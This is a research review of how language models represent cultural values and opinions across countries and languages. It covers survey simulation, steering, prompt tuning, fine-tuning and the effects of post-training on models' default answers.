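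If age and income predict a person's opinions too poorly, a prompt can describe the person's values instead. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues) tested this in May 2026 on 12 models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families. It covered the United Kingdom and nine countries at the outer edge of the Inglehart–Welzel map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden.

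The researchers drew real respondents from each country's World Values Survey sample and turned each respondent's answers to the ten map questions into a persona made of short sentences. For each persona, the model gave a probability for every possible answer to 35 other survey questions. The researchers averaged these probabilities across each country's personas to predict the country's distribution of answers.

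The sentences had to avoid suggesting more than the respondent had said. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality may not hold conservative views on everything else. Predictions were worse without this precaution.

For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted country averages better than the country's name or a demographic description did. The improvement was largest for countries that the models otherwise represented poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made a modest difference with value personas but a large one with demographic descriptions. A few personas produced much of the improvement.

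The predicted answers remained too concentrated, even though the personas came from people who disagreed with one another. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. On an ordered scale this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β · r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is that option's number on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and the researchers chose β to keep the average answer the same. They set T using all the questions except the one they were predicting. This brought the diversity of the predicted answers much closer to that of the human answers.

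This corrects the amount of disagreement but deliberately leaves the average unchanged, even when it is wrong. The added variation comes from a mathematical adjustment, so it doesn't show which people disagree or why. Abels and colleagues caution that better predictions for populations do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. The method also requires survey data on values from the target country, so it is least useful where nobody has run a survey.

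### Knowledge, prompts and scales

Predicted differences between societies could be too small or in the wrong pattern for three reasons. The model may lack information about a society, the prompt may fail to bring out information the model has, or the model may rank the societies correctly but convert that ranking badly into numbers.

Poor use of the scale explains Wang's reversed rankings, because labelling the ends of the scale largely corrected them. It is a weak explanation for the results on everyday norms. The pattern correlations there were not high, as they would have been if the models had only squeezed correct differences into too narrow a range. Switching to a scale from 0 to 100 hardly changed the spread ratios. When rating different scenarios within one society, the models spread their answers 33 to 58 percent more widely than people did, so they had no general tendency to avoid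 the ends of the scale.

Prompts explain part of the problem. Prompting in local languages improved the pattern for all four models. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, instead of asking for respondents' average rating, raised the spread ratio for all four and the correlation for three. The gains were modest, and no prompt brought the average pattern correlation above 0.43. The form of the request matters more for distributions of opinion, as the earlier comparison between stated percentages and simulated respondents showed.

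Missing knowledge is the most likely main cause of the weak results on ordinary behaviour. It would explain why the models do well on kissing and badly on talking, and why they fail to distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia in either language. Eriksson and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their tests cannot tell the explanations apart. An untried prompt might still produce better answers.

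Once a model had a description of a Ghanaian respondent's values, it could better predict how other Ghanaians answered other questions, which takes some understanding of how opinions fit together. This suggests that the name "Ghana" alone did not give the model an accurate picture of the values Ghanaians hold and how much they disagree. Scaling up the differences a model predicts between societies could correct their size on topics where it ranks the societies well, but it would mainly enlarge the model's mistakes on most everyday norms.

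## Evidence from writing, recommendations and other everyday requests

Few people ask a model survey questions, such as rating abortion from 1 to 10. According to OpenAI's 2026 analysis *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, seeking information and clarification is the largest category of use outside work, while people at work more often have ChatGPT edit, code or analyse something. Survey findings matter to these users only if a model's default and its response to a cultural cue are similar to those in surveys when it gives advice, recommends a singer or finishes a sentence.

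### Advice on the subjects of survey questions

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, both in the survey's own wording and as requests for advice on the same subjects. For example, the question about how justifiable homosexuality is became a request from a parent who wanted to know what to do because their son had just come out as gay.

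The model's survey answers correlated most strongly with average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, the model's answer fell outside the range of the averages for 90 countries. For instance, it rated homosexuality 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that the model holds positions no human population holds. However, an answer of 10 would be ordinary for an individual, because a country can only average 9.02 if many people there answer 9 or 10.

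For the advice requests, the prompt either named no country or began with "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored each reply by the answer it implied on the survey's scale. Naming a country changed that score in only 25 percent of the 545 combinations of question and country that had survey data, and 60 percent of those changes were towards opinion in the named country. The average effect was about 0.11 standard deviations. Only 3.5 percent of all replies deferred to the user's own culture or values.

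This is stronger anchoring than most surveys found and seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's result that stating a country shifted advice by at least half a standard deviation. But the two studies scored different things. A reply can give more weight to the parents' feelings, and so count as more collectivist, without becoming less accepting of the son. Both studies collected only one reply per combination, and Jeripity Venkata's baseline was ten replies per model.

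How individualist a model's advice is can also vary between situations, which a single overall score would not show. In Jeripity Venkata's study, advice on a woman's career after marriage was 1.85 points more individualist on a five-point scale than local survey answers suggested, while advice on whether to challenge a manager was 0.26 points less individualist. Japan was the only one of ten countries for which the advice was too collectivist overall, by 0.43 points, perhaps because the models relied on an old stereotype of Japanese society.

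### The replies people want and the replies models give

Many requests have several good replies, so a model could serve different people by offering a range. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Community Alignment dataset, compares the replies people prefer with the replies models produce.

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. The researchers generated three of the replies with models and curated them by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3 70B. For 70 percent of the requests, the opposite values were the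 two ends of one of the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

The researchers scored a choice as 1 if the reply was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. They averaged each person's choices to get a score on each axis. They then had 21 models answer the same requests 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge where each reply stood relative to the balanced one. GPT-4o judged 80 to 91 percent of the curated replies correctly.

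In all five countries, people's scores were centred near the balanced position but spread widely in every direction. The English replies of all 21 models were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest average score of any model on each axis and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 percent preferred replies that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's average.

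The 41 percent figure is rough because each person saw only about 14 requests related to the two axes, and the main analysis dropped those where the person chose Llama's ordinary reply. With so few choices, chance alone would scatter people's scores widely, while each model's score covers every request. But chance cannot explain why people's scores centred on the balanced position and the models' scores did not. This difference agrees with the survey evidence that models lean towards self-expression, and it shows that the lean affects ordinary requests. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival-oriented replies.

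The models could write the missing replies when asked. When the researchers drew four separate replies to a request, the set included at least one traditional reply 15 percent of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30 percent of the time. When they instead asked for all four replies at once and said that the replies should "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent, although the instruction did not say which values to include. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably have this effect.

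Zhang and colleagues call the second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The method matters for training because developers often adjust models using people's choices among a few candidate replies. If all the candidates are secular, a religious person cannot express a preference for a religious one. In tests with two Llama models, fine-tuning on ordinary candidates hardly moved the models towards a chosen value. After fine-tuning on the more varied candidates, the model's reply fitted that value better than the original model's in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The researchers used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

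These coverage figures measure only whether a kind of reply is present. A set with one traditional reply passes even if a religious Brazilian or Indian would find that reply unconvincing.

### Diversity across many answers

A related idea is to ask one question several times, with a different cultural cue each time, and combine the answers. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main experiments used English, Chinese and Japanese. In the fullest version, each prompt gave the model a name, a birthplace and a favourite food from the matching culture. "Multilingual" prompts were in that culture's language, while "multicultural" prompts gave the same details in English.

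The researchers measured the diversity of the combined answers by entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of answers that fall in category i. Suppose a model says four times whether it agrees with a statement. If it agrees every time, the entropy is 0. If it agrees three times, the entropy is 0.81, and if it agrees twice, the entropy is 1, the maximum for two categories. The study rescaled its scores so that the maximum is 1 for any number of categories.

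One task used statements about social norms, such as "You should not feel obligated to go to your family reunions". The table shows the entropy of agreement and disagreement over three answers. The random personas had different jobs and personalities but no cultural details.

| Model | Reworded English prompts | Random personas | Cultural details in English | Cultural details in three languages |
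|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.245 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.048 | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.469 |

Three answers can only be unanimous or split two to one, so these scores are roughly the share of statements on which the answers split. For GPT-4o, that share rose from about 8 to about 25 percent. The researchers had chosen statements that 25 to 75 percent of human annotators agreed with. Three annotators picked at random would split on at least 56 percent of such statements, so GPT-4o's answers were still much more uniform than people's, even with the best prompts.

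The second task asked for names of people in various professions, such as inspiring writers. Entropy, which here measured the mix of nationalities, ethnicities and regions, rose from 0.31–0.33 to 0.39–0.43 with the fullest multilingual prompts.

Entropy does not measure accuracy for any one country. If 90 percent of people in one country agree with a statement and 90 percent in another disagree, both countries have an entropy of 0.47. A model that swapped their opinions would match the entropy of each country exactly. A model that flipped a coin would have even higher entropy, while being wrong about both. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the highest entropy on social norms, which could reflect unstable answers as easily as cultural knowledge. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) likewise argues that differences between simulated cultures are realistic only if they follow differences between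 people.

The researchers did check the names for accuracy, sampling 105 Chinese names from the models' answers for each kind of prompt and having people search for each one online. With the simpler cue "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", 92 of the names belonged to someone in the right profession when the prompt was in Chinese, and 77 when it was in English. With the fuller cultural details, the numbers were 97 and 85.

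On survey questions, by contrast, naming a nationality in English often worked better than using the local language. One possible reason is that naming a Chinese singer requires recalling a fact that may appear mostly in Chinese text.

### Meals, books and the morals of stories

Recommendations and stories can also show which details a model chooses without a list of options. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for short texts about a person doing everyday activities, such as having dinner or reading a favourite book. The models included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts, written in 13 languages, either named one of 19 countries or regions, gave only a typical personal name, or contained no cultural cue. Each model wrote 500 texts per prompt.

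GPT-4o-mini then picked out the dishes, books and other items, and software matched them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records where many of them come from. Because an entry has the same number in every language, the researchers could compare the texts without translating them. They used four measures:

- Granularity is how specific the items are, so "Peking duck" scores higher than "meat".
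- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Specificity is the share of items that come from the target country.
- Consensus is the number of items that appear in two languages, divided by the number that appear in either.

Naming a country in the prompt increased specificity most when the prompt was in English. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that English brings out more cultural knowledge. But texts in a local language already contained more local items before the prompt named a country, which left less room for an increase. The next table adds the gain to the starting level for Llama 3.1 8B.

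| Target country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9% | 22% | 22% |
| China | 3% | 18% | 20% |
| Turkey | 6% | 18% | 13% |
| Germany | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| India | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Iran | 3% | 5% | 5% |

By this count, English has no consistent advantage. The low shares mean that a reader in Iran would find little local detail, but they are not necessarily errors, since people everywhere eat rice and drink tea.

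The default was not clearly American either. When English prompts named no country, 3.8 percent of the items in Llama 3.1 8B's texts were Italian and 0.4 percent were American. A value survey would not detect this, because it has no questions about food.

It would also not detect repetition. One set of 500 texts, generated from English prompts about an American reading a favourite book, mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times. A model can therefore have a default close to American opinion and still give a very narrow picture of American life. Across all countries and topics, DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 15 different items and Llama 3.1 8B about 37. Using a country's own language raised the average from 23.6 to 26.5, with many exceptions.

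In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied how stories are interpreted rather than factual knowledge. They translated summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into the languages of all 14 countries. Three people then wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals similar in meaning to people's, and human judges preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did and relied on a narrower set of widely shared values.

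The missing variation may be more personal than cultural. Morals written by two people who spoke different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those by two people who spoke the same language were only 0.011 more similar, so most of the variety among the human readers was between individuals. A model's outputs could therefore vary more like those of a group of real people without any more information about their countries.

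*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) measures quality and range separately in such tasks. One measure is how often a model's text falls within the range of what people write, and another is how much of that range the model covers. A model that always wrote the same sensible moral would score well on the first and badly on the second.

### Suggestions that change what people write

Writing tools put a model's words directly into people's own texts. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words to 65 of the participants as they typed, and they could accept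 or ignore the suggestions. The others wrote without help.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier identified the writer's nationality correctly 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The emails contained few references to food or festivals, so the suggestions must also have affected style.

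Agarwal and colleagues compared people in one country who had suggestions with people in the other who had none, to see which group's writing had shifted. Suggestions brought Indians' texts closer to Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations and Americans' texts closer to Indians' by 0.12, both small effects. Part of the difference may be because Indians took more of their text from the model, 53 percent compared with 42 percent for Americans.

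The suggestions leaned towards the West. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, while three of the 36 who had them did. Fifty-four percent of those without suggestions wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent of those with them. These groups are too small to show that the suggestions changed people's choices.

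The clearest examples are in texts where people kept their own topic. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions still mentioned lamps, fireworks and cleaning the home to welcome prosperity, but it left out the worship and added general phrases such as "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A test of cultural knowledge would reveal few problems with the second version, because it is accurate even though it lacks religious detail.

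The suggestions also made writers within each country more similar, so some of the convergence was a general standardisation of English prose. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced Indians' errors no more than Americans'. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

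Convergence may also depend on the kind of tool. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who discussed dilemmas with a chatbot reused its words and ideas in advice they wrote themselves, but their advice did not become detectably more alike. The chatbot's replies followed each person's questions, whereas an autocomplete tool works from only a few typed words. The conversations did shift people's values in a common direction, towards personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task.

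### Conversations with real users

Researchers designed the requests used in all of these experiments. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in the 20 most common languages on the company's website. Users asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 for help with something subjective. A Claude model recorded which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers condensed these into four axes, such as warmth versus rigor. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

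Replies differed most between languages on the axis from warmth to rigor. Replies in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, with more praise for the user's ideas, while those in English and Russian were the most rigorous, with more challenges to the user's assumptions. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is.

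The Decoder, a news site, notes that the four axes capture only about 15 percent of the variation that remains after the adjustments. It adds that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, was one of the three models under study, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out a bias between languages in the labels.

The study supports the survey finding that the language of a prompt changes a model's replies, but it provides little evidence on whether the changes suit the users. A warm reply to a question about divorce may favour divorce or oppose it, and the study did not compare the replies with the advice Hindi or Russian speakers give one another. Survey evidence gives reason to doubt that the changes suit users, since Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgments varied with language without preserving the moral differences between countries.

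There is little evidence from deployed systems. The main study comes from the company that makes Claude, covers only that company's products and groups users by language. It cannot show whether Claude responds differently to a Spanish speaker in Mexico than to one in Spain, or whether either gets advice that people around them would consider sensible.

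## Changing the default with better prompts, internal steering or training

Attempts to change a model's answers can also help explain its default. If one added sentence or a small internal adjustment produces accurate local answers, the model already had the information but wasn't using it. If only new data helps, the information was probably missing. A method can raise a score just by fitting the model to one questionnaire, so a fair test needs questions that the method did not use.

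### One sentence about where the user lives

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, the 2025 study that asked GPT-4o about the colour of pumpkins, measured how much a stated country adds to the language of a prompt. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues built a benchmark of about 12,000 items covering the United States, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. Each item offers two answers, one of them American. Some ask which name or city is most likely the user's, and others ask about food, traditions and laws. For Turkey, the study's gap between explicit and implicit context is

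gap = share correct in English after "I live in Turkey" − share correct in Turkish with no country stated

The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models. It averaged 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B. The largest gap, 68 points, was in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Putting one local word before the question, such as a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller for every model. The models therefore had much of the information and needed only a slightly stronger cue to use it.

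However, the gap exaggerates the models' failure. Someone who writes in French may live in Senegal, and a prompt without context doesn't reveal which city the user lives in. GPT-4o declined 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions when the prompt gave no context, which is reasonable. The default also wasn't simply American. Gemma 2 9B gave the American answer to 60 percent of the questions for the United States when the prompt was in English and didn't state the country, not far above chance, and to 90 percent when it did.

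Stating a country also made the models' writing more uniform. The researchers collected 30 replies to each of 24 requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish. With a stated country, the average similarity between replies rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. It also rose for the other three models in this test. A language model acting as judge also rated the replies as more stereotypical when a country was stated.

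### Steering from inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which updates the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. To find where cultural context takes effect, Veselovsky and colleagues copied Gemma 2 9B's internal state from one prompt into its processing of another. The first prompt specified a country and had options labelled A and B, while the second specified no country and had options labelled 1 and 2.

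When the researchers copied the state at an early layer, the second prompt's answer did not change. When they copied it at a late layer, the model answered with a letter, carrying over the first prompt's answer. Between about layers 23 and 30, the model often answered with a number but chose the local option, so the state there carried the cultural context without a finished answer. Copying the state from a translated prompt that named no country had a weaker effect at the same layers.

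The researchers then turned this context into a steering vector:

v = average state with the country stated − average state without it

new state = old state + α·v

Adding the vector while the model answers imitates the effect of stating the country in the prompt, but leaves the prompt unchanged. The number α sets how strongly the vector is applied. The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that are local.

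| Questions | No country stated | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's likely city | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| User's likely name | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, traditions and laws (written by a model) | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench (an existing test of cultural knowledge) | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering closed almost two thirds of the gap for cities but only about a fifth or less for the two sets of broader cultural questions. The method is therefore much better at giving the model the user's location than at improving its answers about customs.

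The best evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use comes from a vector that the researchers averaged over all the countries except the one they were testing. When they tested Turkey, the vector contained nothing specific to that country, yet it raised the share of Turkish answers from 56 to 68 percent. It brought a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures, which suggests that it did more than push the model away from the American option.

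Steered replies were also more varied than replies to prompts that stated the country. Their average similarity across five languages was 0.338, compared with 0.372 when the prompt stated the country and 0.331 when it did not. The judging model rated them as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. Steering's weaker effect may explain part of this advantage, since texts with less local content have less room for stereotypes. No one from the cultures studied rated the texts.

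*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a second study of Gemma 2 9B, also found local information that the model does not use by default. It identified internal features that respond to Indian cuisine and institutions, Japanese governance and Middle Eastern food, but the model defaulted overwhelmingly to English-speaking cultures when a prompt didn't specify a culture.

Neither study shows that steering can reproduce a country's opinions, which may be harder because a society can be traditional about religion and permissive about something else. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested one fixed vector per country on the model Phi-4, as a comparison for its own method. It suggests that a single direction is a poor match for a target with six attributes, though a more thorough search might find better vectors.

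### Prompts written by software

Eren and colleagues, who repeated the cultural-map test on five open-weight models, also used a program called DSPy to improve the sentence that names the country. DSPy asks a language model to propose instructions, tests them and keeps those that score best. Here, the best-scoring instructions were those that put the model's answers closest, on average, to the target countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

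The researchers tuned each instruction on 80 percent of the countries and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every country was used for testing. They compared two search methods, each with either a small model (Llama 3.2 1B) or a large one (GPT-OSS 120B) proposing the instructions. For four of the five models (all but Llama 3.3 70B), the largest improvement over the handwritten prompt came from the more thorough method, MIPROv2, with the large model proposing instructions. For Gemma 3 and the two GPT-OSS models, the other combinations helped little or not at all.

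With the tuned prompt, GPT-OSS 120B was 4.29 units closer to Jordan than it was by default, but only 0.14 units closer to the United States. Most of the difference probably reflects how far each country was from the default.

The tuned instructions contained no survey data about the test countries, so the better answers for them must have come from something the model had already learned. This may have been knowledge of those countries or a general tendency that improves results on the map, such as avoiding extreme answers. Tuning and testing used the same ten questions, so the results cannot show whether the improvement extends to others. The method also leaves the default unchanged, because the instruction works only when a prompt names a country.

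### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised dataset, so it can add information the model lacks. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model about a population or only about particular questions. The researchers described 63 demographic groups from China, Slovakia and the United States to each model and asked how important God was to a member of each group. They then measured the distance between the model's 100 answers and the survey answers, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for answers at opposite ends of the scale.

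The researchers fine-tuned each of two models on answers from the five groups it had represented worst. They used 1,180 answers from American groups for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and 1,003 answers from Chinese groups for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. Each answer was the group's most common one to a question unrelated to religion. The table shows how the distance between the models' answers and the survey answers changed on the question about God. A minus sign means a better fit.

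| Model | Five target groups | Other Chinese groups | Slovak groups | Other American groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B, trained on American answers | −16.8% | +50.2% | −10.4% | +6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese answers | +13.9% | +27.6% | +1.6% | −13.5% |

Bielik improved for all five target groups, but the other American groups did not benefit overall. Before training, its five worst-represented groups were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. Training had apparently changed the average offset by raising the model's answers for everyone, rather than improving its response to cues. The higher answers suited religious Americans and Slovaks but not secular Chinese respondents.

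Qwen's answers seem to have risen too, even though its training data came from Chinese groups, who attach little importance to God. Since both models moved in the same direction after training on opposite kinds of data, they may have learned a habit in how to use the answer scale, rather than anything about Americans or Chinese people. A single question is not enough to rule this out.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, used a more demanding form of training with Llama 3.1 8B. Their method takes pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic, such as rural and urban women with the same education and marital status in the same country. It measures how the distribution of survey answers changes between the two groups, and trains the model to change its own answer probabilities in the same way:

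effect of living in a city = P(answer | urban, all else equal) − P(answer | rural, all else equal)

A second part of the training raises the probability of each group's most common answer, because a model could get all the differences right and still have the wrong overall level.

The training data came from the World Values Survey in 14 countries. The test used a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme, for 11 of them. Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria lacked comparable data in that survey, so their test used a held-out fifth of the World Values Survey. The average score rose from 81.3 to 85.9 out of 100 with one characteristic in the prompt, and from 80.6 to 85.4 with four. In the one-characteristic test, the gain averaged 3.7 points in the 11 countries with a new survey and 7.9 in the three African countries. Part of the African gain may therefore come from training on the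 same questionnaire.

The gain on a new survey is the best evidence here that fine-tuning can teach a model more than how to do well on a benchmark. But the score also rises when the model's answer probabilities are spread more like real opinions, so the gain doesn't show how well the model distinguishes countries. Every prompt described a person from a named country, so the evaluation didn't test the model's default answers.

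Training only on the most common answers lowered the average score by about one point. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on such answers, which may help explain their poor results. An existing method, SimLLM, improved the score by 3.2 points, so much of the gain does not depend on comparing paired groups. SimLLM did better than the new method for Ethiopia.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that training a model on survey data can make its predictions of individual answers more accurate while making it understate disagreement more. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 70B on 15 World Values Survey questions in 12 countries, then had it predict individual respondents' answers to six others. Training raised its accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for always choosing a question's most common answer. But the standard deviation of its answers within a country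 fell, on average, from 64 to 50 percent of that of people's actual answers. In Nigeria, it fell to 11 percent.

Some narrowing is expected. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible single predictions from such short descriptions would keep only about 31 percent of the spread on average. The model kept far less than that in Nigeria but at least 70 percent in the five Western countries. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale. That answer is wrong as a prediction of Kenyan opinion, though many people would want a model to give it by default.

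Training on richer data may help. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned only on the World Values Survey did not distinguish cultures well and lost factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of social situations to the training data kept cultures more distinct and preserved more factual knowledge.

### Training a default on purpose

Most studies examine finished models, whose training is partly secret. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) instead trained defaults into GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 and observed how these defaults formed. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism and collectivism, and trained the models to prefer one end.

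The default changed almost at once. Well before the models had seen all the training questions, they chose the trained side on nearly all new ones, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt described it and told them to follow it. This was mainly because they lost the ability to recognise which action matched the description. Outright refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures.

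The researchers then trained the Llama models only to identify which action expressed which value. After a few updates, the models recognised the right action and followed instructions for either side on more than 90 percent of new questions, up from almost none, but largely kept their trained default. Default anchoring and prompt sensitivity can therefore change separately, and a model that has stopped responding to a cue may need very little training to respond to it again.

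The recovery may be partly due to wording, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the instructions. The instructions also described a value, such as personal autonomy, and did not name a country, so a model could follow them perfectly without knowing how individualist Egyptians are.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to change the default itself. A developer sets target shares for different views, and training penalises the model for straying from them. With two views, the best result is a compromise between p, a view's share under ordinary training, and q, its target share:

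new share ∝ p^(1−a) · q^a

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the target shifts the shares. For example, if ordinary training gives two views shares of 95 and 5 percent and the target is an even split, setting a to 0.5 changes the shares to 81 and 19 percent. In two early trials with a Llama 3 8B model, the method moved the default closer to its target while training on another value continued. The developer still has to choose the target shares.

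### Where the default comes from

Common explanations are the text a model first learns from, the later training that turns it into an assistant, and the form of the survey questions, but none of these is enough by itself.

The first explanation is that models take on the assumptions of the large amount of English text they learn from. The internal features of Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this, but adding text from elsewhere does not reliably move the default. Nguyen and Ahmad tested AceGPT-7B, which had extra training on Arabic text, and three Qwen2.5 models trained heavily on Chinese. AceGPT did not move towards Arab values, even with a generous allowance for its refusals, and the Qwen models leaned towards self-expression, as models usually do. The questions were in English, which probably favours the assumptions of English text. However, Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek's models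 stayed closer to American than to Chinese answers even when asked in Chinese.

Assistant training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. Feedback training then rewards the replies that people or other models prefer. Dierking and colleagues show why feedback can turn a slight preference into a strong default. In the standard mathematical form of this training, the best possible model satisfies

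new probability of a reply ∝ old probability · exp(β · reward)

where a larger β allows the model to move further from its starting point. If two views start out equally likely and β times the difference in reward is 3, the favoured view becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. A small majority among the people giving feedback could have this effect.

Ziaei made the most relevant comparison of a model before and after this training, following Llama 3.1 70B from its base version, which had learned only to predict text, through the three stages that turned it into Tulu 3. The table shows the standard deviation of the model's answers within countries, relative to that of people's answers.

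| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred replies | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap between Western and other countries opened during instruction tuning, before any feedback training. In this model family, the example replies used in instruction tuning are therefore more likely than the later rewards to have caused the loss of variety. The base model's overall distributions were closest to people's, but its answers varied too much and its average error was larger. The comparison covers disagreement within countries and does not show whether differences between countries shrank at the same stage.

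Assistant training also pushes different models in different cultural directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama much more likely to allow personal preferences and Qwen slightly more so, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that feedback training made Qwen3-4B overstate the importance of God to Chinese people, because raters may see a low answer as disrespectful. They did not test the base model, so this is a guess.

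Nguyen and Ahmad favour the third explanation and attribute the Western lean mainly to the questionnaire, which consists of ten survey questions asked in English. But the questionnaire cannot be the main cause, because Zhang and colleagues found the same secular and self-expressive tendency when 21 models answered everyday requests. The form of a question does still matter. Wedgwood and colleagues got better answers from most models by asking for a forecast instead of role-play. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a whole distribution of answers, it showed the disagreement about wife-beating that had been missing, though accuracy fell by 12 points.
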